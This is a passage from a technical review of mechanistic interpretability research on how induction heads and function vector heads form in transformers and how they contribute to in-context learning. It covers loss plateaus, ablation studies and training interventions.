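The order in which the parts learn can also explain the jump. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a classifier. The network receives eight labeled items and then a query, which it must assign one of 32 labels. Reddy tested in-context learning on kinds of item that had never appeared in training.

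Accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network increasingly chose labels that were in the prompt, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The query also paid more attention to labels in general. The two attention patterns that make up an induction circuit appeared only at the jump. Each label attended to the item before it, and the query attended to the correct label.

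Reddy reduced this circuit to three numbers. Here $p$ is how strongly a label attends to the item before it, $m$ is how strongly the query matches what the label has picked up, and $c$ is how well the classifier turns a retrieved label into an answer. For $N$ pairs in the prompt and $M$ possible labels, the loss is

$$L = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,c, \qquad y = \frac{e^p}{e^p + N}\,m$$

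Here, $z$ is the correct label's lead over other labels in the prompt, and $z'$ is its lead over labels outside the prompt. The extra attention the query gives to the correct label depends on $y$.

The slow phase begins with all three numbers at zero. At that point $y$ is zero, so $z$ is zero whatever the value of $c$, and the loss can fall only if $c$ increases, which raises $z'$. Near the start, the effect of $m$ on the loss is proportional to $c$, and the effect of $p$ is proportional to the product of $m$ and $c$. Copying therefore has to improve before matching can, and matching before attention to the previous item. The exponentials then steepen the loss further, because attention shifts faster as $y$ grows. Reddy describes the result as a cliff in the loss, and suggests that similar cliffs may explain sudden gains in other multi-step tasks.

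Reddy chose this formula to imitate a trained network, and it leaves out random variation in training and overlap between the item vectors. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same three numbers from a network in which every weight could change. The network has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item's vector, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$. They proved that training moves these weights within a space of 19 dimensions for any $D$.

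The proof uses symmetry. If rotating all the item vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, it must also leave the average gradient unchanged, and very few patterns of weights meet that condition. The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero and that each update averages over all possible data. It also assumes a modified architecture that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the running sum.

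When Muşat and colleagues trained this network, only the three quantities corresponding to $p$, $m$ and $c$ became large, out of 19. Training those three alone gave nearly the same curve, with a slightly earlier jump. The reduction from 19 quantities to three is an experimental finding, and the proof does not cover it.

### Do simpler strategies help or get in the way?

According to Reddy, the slow phase makes the jump possible because learning to favour labels that appear in the prompt trains the classifier that the finished circuit will need. To test this, Reddy put every possible label into every prompt, so that favouring those labels gave no advantage. Only two of six runs of the simplified model then found the in-context solution, while the other four drifted slowly towards a worse one. The full network also no longer found the in-context solution reliably.

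Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a case where a simpler strategy seems to hold the network back. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. With $k$ symbols, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ follows $i$ is

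$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $N_i$ counts the earlier occurrences of $i$ that another symbol followed, and $c_{ij}$ counts how often that symbol was $j$. For instance, if the current symbol has occurred ten times before and C followed it six times, a network with three symbols should give C a probability of 7/13, or about 54%.

The networks went through three stages. They first gave every symbol the same probability. They then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence so far, regardless of the current symbol. After a long plateau, they switched rapidly to predicting from the correct pair counts. By then their first layer attended to the previous symbol, and their second layer attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A one-layer transformer never made the switch. When each symbol depended on the previous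 two, larger networks similarly went through four stages.

Edelman and colleagues then trained networks on chains in which single-symbol counts carried no information. These networks learned much faster and skipped the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model suggests why. At first, the gradient pushes the first layer to attend mostly to the current position, which supports single-symbol counts but not induction. The gradient pushes it towards the previous position only after the second layer has begun to match symbols. They proved that two training steps can be enough to reach the pair-count solution, but the proof requires carefully chosen settings and a switch to harder examples after the first step.

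The findings of Reddy and of Edelman and colleagues are compatible. A partial strategy can help the full circuit form when it trains something the circuit uses, such as the classifier, and can delay the circuit when it trains something else, such as attention to the current position. It is therefore hard to predict from either result whether learning simple word statistics speeds up or delays induction heads in a language model.

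### How long the plateau lasts

In the two-factor example, the length of the wait depends only on how weak the parts are at the start. In a transformer, it also depends on the length of the prompt, because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly and the right token gets a smaller share when the prompt is longer.

Muşat and colleagues worked out the consequences for the three-number version of their network. With $N$ pairs in the prompt, the first useful answer that the network can give is an average of all the items and labels in the prompt, of which the correct label makes up about $1/(2N)$. The copying number $c$ therefore needs time proportional to $N$. Matching then has to learn from a signal that both layers have diluted, so $m$ needs time proportional to $N^2$, and $p$ follows soon after. The total time is

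$$t = \Theta(N^2)$$

which means that for long prompts, doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about four times as long. The proof assumes that only these three numbers can change and that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other. It also assumes that the query always refers to the last pair, although the network has no direct way to exploit that.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) suggests more generally that plateaus are likely whenever the answer depends on a few tokens among many. In its simplest task, a network receives $T$ vectors of $d$ numbers and has to apply a fixed transformation to the last one. The network must learn both the transformation and which vector to attend to. At first, attention gets no learning signal because the transformation is still useless, and the transformation improves slowly because only $1/T$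 of the attention falls on the last vector. As each improves, the other is learned faster. Zucchet and colleagues derived from the equations for this process that the plateau's length grows as $\sqrt{d}\,T$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The same analysis shows how repetition shortens the wait. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the prompt, the plateau becomes $B$ times shorter. If one particular vector fills the relevant place in a share $p$ of all training sequences, the length is proportional to

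$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 64$, using the same vector in half of the sequences cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length. The network quickly learns the transformation for that vector. Doing so teaches it where to attend, which helps it learn the rest.

The derivation greatly simplifies attention by treating the attention to each position as a free number that doesn't depend on the content. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a recall task that needs an induction head. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. This is close to the factor of four in the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, even though the networks and training methods differ. Repetition within prompts made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across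 prompts made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition led the networks to overfit, for instance by choosing the most frequent value in the prompt.

Both predictions fit less well with the natural-text experiments of Aoyama and colleagues. In their equation, longer passages make induction heads appear after *fewer* updates. One likely reason is that a longer passage contains more repeated phrases and trains the model at every position, whereas the recall task has only one query per prompt. Extra repetition also did not make the heads appear earlier, perhaps because ordinary text already contains so much repetition that adding more makes little difference.

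### A phase transition in the amount of data

None of these small-model curves is discontinuous in training time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a phase transition in the physics sense, but it occurs as the amount of training data increases.

They consider a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at each position, which is the first half of an induction circuit. For each number of training sequences, they calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the data and a prior that favors small weights. The calculation does not cover how training would reach that pattern.

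With ordinary attention and little data, attending equally to the whole sequence works better than attending to the previous token. The two patterns are equally good at about 300 sequences in the main example. Above that threshold, the best pattern jumps to attending to the previous token with no intermediate patterns, a change physicists call a first-order transition. The threshold grows with sequence length $\ell$ roughly as $\ell \ln^2 \ell$.

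With linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the normalisation, the network first begins to attend evenly to the whole sequence, in a continuous transition, and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. In this theory, therefore, the exponential in ordinary attention makes the change abrupt.

Networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, matched the predictions closely. But each point on these curves is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the curves do not show a jump during a single run. The theory also assumes very wide networks, strong regularisation and random tokens, and it leaves out the second half of the induction circuit. Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in ordinary transformers may appear without warning. It does in the best solution of their model, but real training runs can show earlier signs inside the network.

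### More than one stage

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found such signs in a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on natural text. They tracked an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. They divided training into stages at the points where this estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for what changed in each stage.

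| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow which in its training data |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common phrases of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

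Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, although neither the model's predictions nor its attention patterns showed induction yet. The circuit also formed less suddenly than a logarithmic plot suggests, because the stage in which the induction heads appeared took as many steps as all of the training before it.

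Previous-token heads formed before induction heads in this model, whereas in the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, attention to the previous item forms last. This is probably because knowing the previous token helps predict common phrases in natural text, so a previous-token head can be useful before any induction head exists, unlike in the artificial tasks. If so, language models have a less severe version of the problem in the two-factor example.

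Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random seeds, but they don't claim that the stages are universal. They also haven't shown that changes in the local learning coefficient cause the changes in the model.

An induction circuit can copy an answer from the prompt, but many few-shot prompts don't contain the answer. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025). They defined three tasks, each of which labels the same 64 kinds of item differently. A prompt shows four item-label pairs from one task and then a new item. The network has to identify the task and then retrieve the new item's label from its weights.

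With one head per layer, accuracy levelled off at 30–40%, then at about 75%, and finally reached 100%. On the first plateau the network ignored the examples and used only the new item, which identifies the right label for about one task in three.

On the next plateau it used the labels in the prompt but not the items they belonged to. This helps by elimination. Suppose that there are only two tasks, that no two items share a label within a task, and that the new item is "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If "red" already belongs to another item in the prompt, the answer must be "blue". With eight kinds of item and four examples, this happens 4/7 of the time, and the network can guess in the remaining cases, so its expected accuracy is

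$$\frac{4}{7} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{7} \approx 79\%$$

When Minegishi and colleagues restricted networks to this strategy, the networks matched such predictions almost exactly. The strategy also works when the labels in the prompt are shuffled, which could help explain why large language models often do well with randomly assigned labels.

To reach 100%, the network had to combine each label with its item, much as a previous-token head does, and then use the combined pairs to identify the task.

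With two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly. One head specialised in the new item while the other learned to use the examples. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve does not rule out sudden changes in the circuits that produce it.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, using prompts with two labelled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from the labels to the reviews peaked in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was stronger in middle and later layers. This order agrees with the finished circuit in the small model. But they averaged over all the heads in each layer and studied only the finished model, so their results don't show that these patterns caused the model's answers or emerged in stages.

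### When in-context learning fades

In-context learning doesn't always last once it forms. In many of these tasks, the labels stay the same throughout training, so the network can either read the answer from the prompt or memorise it. Reddy found that the outcome depends on which it learns faster. More kinds of item slow memorisation, and more examples of the relevant kind in each prompt speed up in-context learning. When a few kinds of item were common and many were rare, as with words in a language, the network memorised the common ones and used the prompt for the rest.

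In Reddy's network, in-context learning persisted once it had appeared. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes larger networks in which it appeared and then gave way to memorised answers while the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not reveal the change. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, may help in-context learning last. Reddy suggests that larger networks trained on limited data might slowly memorise it and no longer need the prompt. The networks of Edelman and colleagues could not have memorised their data in this way because the study assumes unlimited data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out.

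*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) predicts that in-context learning should fade when memorised answers end up more accurate than answers from the prompt. In one of its experiments, only half of the examples in the prompts were relevant, and in-context learning weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared. In another, where every prompt was relevant, it didn't weaken.

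In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid strategy, which relies on both the weights and the prompt, replaces in-context learning. The two strategies compete, but they also share parts of their circuits. In this set-up, in-context learning could not appear quickly by itself and needed the slow development of the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues used this account to find a different set-up in which in-context learning lasts.

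In-context learning can fade in this way only if memorised answers can replace information in the prompt. That is less often possible with ordinary text, because names and other details in a new document often can't be memorised in advance. This fits the steady token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues saw after the jump, although one form of in-context learning could have faded while another replaced it.

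### From small models to language models

Most of these networks learn only one skill, so a single circuit can determine the whole loss curve. A language model learns many skills at once, and parallel learning can smooth out visible stages even with only two heads, as in the networks of Minegishi and colleagues.

Small design choices also affect the timing. Many language models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, and Reddy notes that this could make the slow phase unnecessary by giving the network a working copying step from the start. Zucchet and colleagues found that replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the plateau much longer and more sensitive to task difficulty. Muşat and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues both proved their theorems for plain gradient descent, so their formulas may not give the right timing for language models even if the mechanism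 is the same.

The tasks are also narrow. Apart from the one that Minegishi and colleagues designed, nearly all of them are extractive, meaning that the prompt contains the answer or the information needed to calculate it. An induction head solves such tasks efficiently, so it isn't surprising that small networks learn one. The theory therefore explains well why this circuit forms abruptly, but it doesn't show how much of a language model's few-shot ability depends on it.

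## Removing heads from trained models: which ones few-shot learning needs

Researchers have tested how much a language model's few-shot ability depends on induction heads by disabling heads in trained models and measuring what the models can no longer do.

### Induction heads and the token-loss difference

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, disabling one head at a time and measuring the loss on 10,000 passages. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads, from the start of the early jump to the end of training. In the small models with MLPs, they call the evidence that most of the difference depended on induction heads only suggestive.

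No heads were removed from the full-scale models, because larger models have more heads to test and each test takes longer. The compute needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much compute.

In a comment published with the study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a finer test on two-layer models without MLPs. Scherlis and colleagues replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing it. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. A rule that also matched pairs of tokens recovered another 10%, which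 left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained even in such a small model.

These experiments all measured loss on text. They leave open whether a model needs induction heads to learn a task from a few examples.

### Pattern tasks in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly in the openly available models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

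Most of their tasks used the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". In one, the model had to distinguish sequences such as "X H X H" from random letters. In another, a fruit followed by an animal had one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession had the other. No worked example had the same word as the test item in the same role, so the model could not find the answer by matching exact words.

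The table shows the percentage of correct answers with ten examples. A random guess is right half of the time.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
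| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

The largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, which Crosbie and Shutova report as "up to ~32%". Llama-3-8B scored about 50% without examples, so removing those ten or so heads erased roughly three quarters of what it had gained from the examples.

Removing induction heads also reduced the benefit of examples in ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of its heads, all induction heads, cut the gain from ten examples by 64%, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. For film review sentiment, the cut was 113%, so the damaged model did worse with examples than without them. For hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

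Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did more. They conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern. However, in the letter tasks the blocked tokens were the labels, colons and line breaks, and a head could need to attend to the labels for reasons other than copying them.

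### Function vectors

One such reason is to work out what the task is. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, prompts with pairs of opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token. When they added this average to a prompt with a single word and no examples, the model gave the word's opposite 24% of the time. The added vector carried information about which task to perform, without giving the model any answers.

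To find the heads responsible, Todd and colleagues introduced the patching test that Yin and Steinhardt later used. The test averages each head's output at the last token of correct prompts, patches that average into shuffled prompts, and scores the head by how far this restores the right answer.

If $\bar{a}_h^t$ is the average output of head $h$ for task $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is a shuffled prompt and $y$ is the right answer, the score is

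$$S(h) = \operatorname{mean}_{t,\tilde{x}}\left[\,p(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h^t) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})\,\right]$$

For instance, if the insertion raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.14, that prompt contributes 0.04. The average comes from prompts about many countries, so it retains the task they share and little about any particular answer.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads. Over six tasks, adding the vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples and from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy without examples rose from 8% to 84%. All these figures cover only questions the model could already answer when given ten correct examples.

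The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When the vector for opposites was added to a sentence that began by asking what a word means, GPT-J completed the sentence with the word's opposite 55% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector. The vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation that later layers carry out.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson described similar task vectors in the same year, and Yin and Steinhardt credit both groups with the discovery. There were then two proposed mechanisms for in-context learning, induction heads and function vector heads, each with its own evidence. The two kinds of head are easy to confuse because function vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples, as an induction head also would. But Todd and colleagues found that some function vector heads did not show the induction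 pattern on other repeated text.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing heads, so that a head could not rank highly just because it helped with a test task.

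The top 2% of heads by each score were mostly different. In seven models the two groups had no head in common, and in the other five they shared 5–15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is one to three heads out of about 20. Function vector heads tended to be slightly deeper in the network.

But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high by function vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry information about the task.

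Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1–20% of heads by each ranking without accounting for the overlap between the two sets. Removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. The two accuracy curves converged as they removed more heads, because the two sets overlapped more.

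They then repeated the experiment with a control. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score and removed the next head in the induction ranking instead. They did the same when removing function vector heads, skipping any in the top 2% by induction score.

With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had about the same effect, and the difference grew with model size. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads, and that earlier ablations overstated the importance of induction heads because some of the heads removed score high on both measures.

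The control gives stronger evidence that function vector heads matter than that induction does not. A head that scores high on both measures may be useful because it performs induction, encodes the task, or does both. Sparing the head preserves both functions, so the result shows only that a large model can do without most of its *pure* induction heads.

The two rankings also measure different things. The induction score measures where a head attends in random text, whether or not that helps with anything, while the function vector score measures how much the head improves answers to few-shot questions. It would be surprising if heads with high function vector scores did not matter for other few-shot questions, and using separate test tasks does not remove this advantage.

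The choice of tasks may matter too. Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, whereas Crosbie and Shutova used tasks in which the prompt always contained the right label. Induction heads may be more useful for tasks of that second kind. Crosbie and Shutova also did not exclude function vector heads from the heads they removed, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from losing induction.

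### Why the token-loss difference gives another answer

For the token-loss difference, the order was reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads, even with the control, although the gap was smaller in larger models. In models below 160 million, removing either kind had no clearly greater effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effect that Olsson and colleagues saw in their small models, but those models had a different design, and the two studies disabled heads in different ways.

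In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same control on newly trained models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads again harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

They also measured the damage at each position in a text, which helps explain the reversal. Removing function vector heads made predictions worse from soon after the start of a text, and the damage then stayed about the same, whereas the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. The token-loss difference compares loss at two positions, so harm that is equal at both cancels out. A head can therefore be important for prediction throughout a text and still have almost no effect on this measure.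 In the standard 3-billion-parameter model, removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads even late in the text.

#### Models that rely more on induction

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it gets its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared standard models with two alternatives. A *grown* model starts with four layers, and developers repeatedly copy a block of layers during training until the model reaches full depth. A *looped* model passes its data through the same block of layers more than once.

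At 3 billion parameters, removing larger numbers of induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, although function vector heads remained more important in all of them. Copying layers to build the grown model had also copied induction heads, and ten of its twelve strongest descended from two heads in the original four-layer network.

Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type and size, so chance could account for some of the differences. Their few-shot test also disabled heads only at the end of the prompt and while the model generated its answer, so the heads still worked while the model processed the examples.

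Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, report results that at first seem to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer of models trained on ordinary text, and measured the effect on few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues. The figures are changes relative to each intact model's score.

| Parameters | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
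|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% |

Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from removal, so some of the drop in performance may come from heads that are both induction and function vector heads. They describe the removed heads as the top 2% in each layer, but each layer in these models has only 12 to 24 heads, so removing even one per layer takes out 4–8%. None of the models has more than a billion parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt found that the effect of removing induction heads becomes comparable to that of removing random ones only above that size. Removing random heads also raised the smallest model's scores by 17%, which suggests that its scores are noisy.

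### When each kind of head forms

Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head across eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. These models train for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each.

| | Induction heads | Function vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Scores begin to rise | About step 1,000 | About step 16,000 |
| Training tokens by then | 2 billion | 34 billion |
| Share of training by then | 0.7% | 11% |
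| Later course | Sharp rise, then level or slightly falling | Gradual rise to the end |

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually for the rest of training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the initial rise and function vector heads to the later improvement. If few-shot learning were complete once the induction circuit formed, accuracy would not have kept rising. In Kapl and colleagues' models, the token-loss difference declined during training while few-shot performance improved.

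The curves are less conclusive about steps 1,000 to 16,000, when few-shot accuracy was already improving but function vector scores were still low. Induction heads may have caused the improvement, but the function vector score can also be low for a head that already encodes the task. The score measures how far the right answer recovers, and a model early in training that hasn't learned the capital of Egypt can't recover "Cairo" even if a head encodes the task. Part of the later rise in these scores may therefore reflect growing knowledge elsewhere in the network. The timings are also approximate because there were only eight checkpoints.

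Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, some comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head with a high function vector score later become an induction head, but function vector scores rise late in training, so there was less time for that to happen.

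### Two explanations for the change of role

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about these heads. The first is that a model learns induction, the simpler mechanism, early in training, builds the function vector mechanism out of it, and then largely stops using induction in those heads because encoding the task works better. This would explain why heads change from induction to function vectors rather than the reverse, and why function vector heads appear late. It also fits the small effect of removing pure induction heads from a trained model.

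However, a head does not have to pass through an induction stage to become a function vector head, since some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. Function vector heads also formed when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying during training. In Kapl and colleagues' grown model, two of the original heads produced most of the final induction heads, and two others produced half of the final function vector heads. The second pair may still have performed some induction early on, but they were not the network's main induction heads.

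The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because they divide their attention among several functions, and the shared induction component would explain the correlation between induction scores and function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still harms few-shot learning a lot. If induction were essential to the mechanism, removing those heads should do less harm.

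This objection assumes that the induction score detects every kind of induction, but the score is based on exact repetition of random tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found heads that copy whole words or names. The test uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output just before the word makes "ax" more likely as the second token, the head is probably carrying more than the next token. These *concept induction heads* usually attend to the end of a word, while a standard induction head attends to the next token it will copy.

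Feucht and colleagues removed each kind of induction head from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Without the standard induction heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and opposites. Removing the concept induction heads made it worse at those three tasks, but it could still copy nonsense. When they removed 32 standard induction heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence. Results for two other models were similar, but those for Pythia were less clear. In OLMo 2, some of the strongest concept induction heads had begun as standard ones, which resembles the change Yin and Steinhardt saw. This pattern was also weaker in Pythia.

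A head can therefore perform an abstract form of induction and still score low on random tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives another example, using addition problems whose answers are all one too high. The model carries over an operation, adding one, from the earlier examples, whereas an ordinary induction head would carry over a token. The paper traces this behaviour to several heads that each write part of a "+1" function into the residual stream, in a circuit structured like an induction circuit.

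*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a more direct test. Earlier work had found that function vector heads largely overlap (correlation 0.82) with "symbolic induction" heads, which continue an abstract pattern whatever the tokens are. The experimenters used Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, and two rules: ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. They extracted a function vector for each rule, multiplied it by 25 and added it to prompts without examples, then disabled different groups of heads.

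| | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, readout heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

If the vector supplies what the symbolic induction heads normally produce, a model given the vector should no longer need those heads. This was true for ABB but only partly for ABA. In both cases the model still needed the readout heads, which use the rule to retrieve the right item. For these two rules, function vectors seem to carry the result of an abstract kind of induction, which supports a broader version of the second conjecture. It is still unclear whether the same is true of a task such as naming capitals, where the answer has to come from the model's weights.

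## Changing the training: does in-context learning need the induction jump?

Disabling a head in a finished model (an ablation) can show that the head is necessary for an ability at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, makes this point about induction heads.

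The inference can fail in both directions. A model may rely on induction heads for a task that it would have learned some other way without them. Or early induction heads may be needed to form other circuits and later become superfluous, so that removing them at the end of training does no harm. Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that function vector heads grow out of induction heads is of the second kind, and ablating a finished model cannot settle it.

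Researchers can test such claims by changing the training and seeing what else changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how some language models suddenly develop an internal structure that reflects syntax, and their grammar improves sharply afterwards. Chen and colleagues changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it brought on the improvement in grammar, so one sudden change can be a prerequisite for a later ability.

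### Making induction easier

Olsson and colleagues tested their proposal by blending the previous token's key into each key, so that even one layer can perform induction. In these "smeared key" models, head $h$ uses this key at position $j$:

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

The model learns a single number $\alpha^h$ for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same. In the text about the Dursleys, the key at position 4 becomes a mixture of the keys for "leys" and "urs". A later "urs" can now match that position directly. The value there still encodes only "leys", so the head copies the right token using one layer instead of two.

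If induction heads produce most in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the early jump, and deeper models might show it sooner. If induction is only one of several major mechanisms, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that, with smeared keys, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual.

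This result weakens the rival explanation that the jump comes from learning to combine layers, because the token-loss difference rose even in a one-layer model, which has no layers to combine.

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, meaning that a model that can perform induction needs little else to get one. But a large model may also have other mechanisms, and may replace induction with something better later in training. They rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change makes less difference.

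The intervention is also not specific to induction. A smeared key lets a head search for any pair of neighbouring tokens, which could help with other tasks, such as recognising a name that splits into two tokens. Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. Most importantly, smeared keys make induction easier, but testing whether other abilities depend on induction requires holding it back.

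### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues found that suppressing induction is difficult. They added a penalty for prefix matching to the loss. When they calculated the penalty on artificial sequences, the model stopped matching there but kept copying in ordinary text. When they calculated it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. They also tried resetting any head whose score passed 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model then developed about three times as many induction heads as a normal one.

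They therefore changed what the model gains from copying. Their method, which they first published in November 2025 and later revised, is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a position out of the loss if the token there completes a pair that has already occurred in the passage:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j\,\}$$

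The loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all other positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

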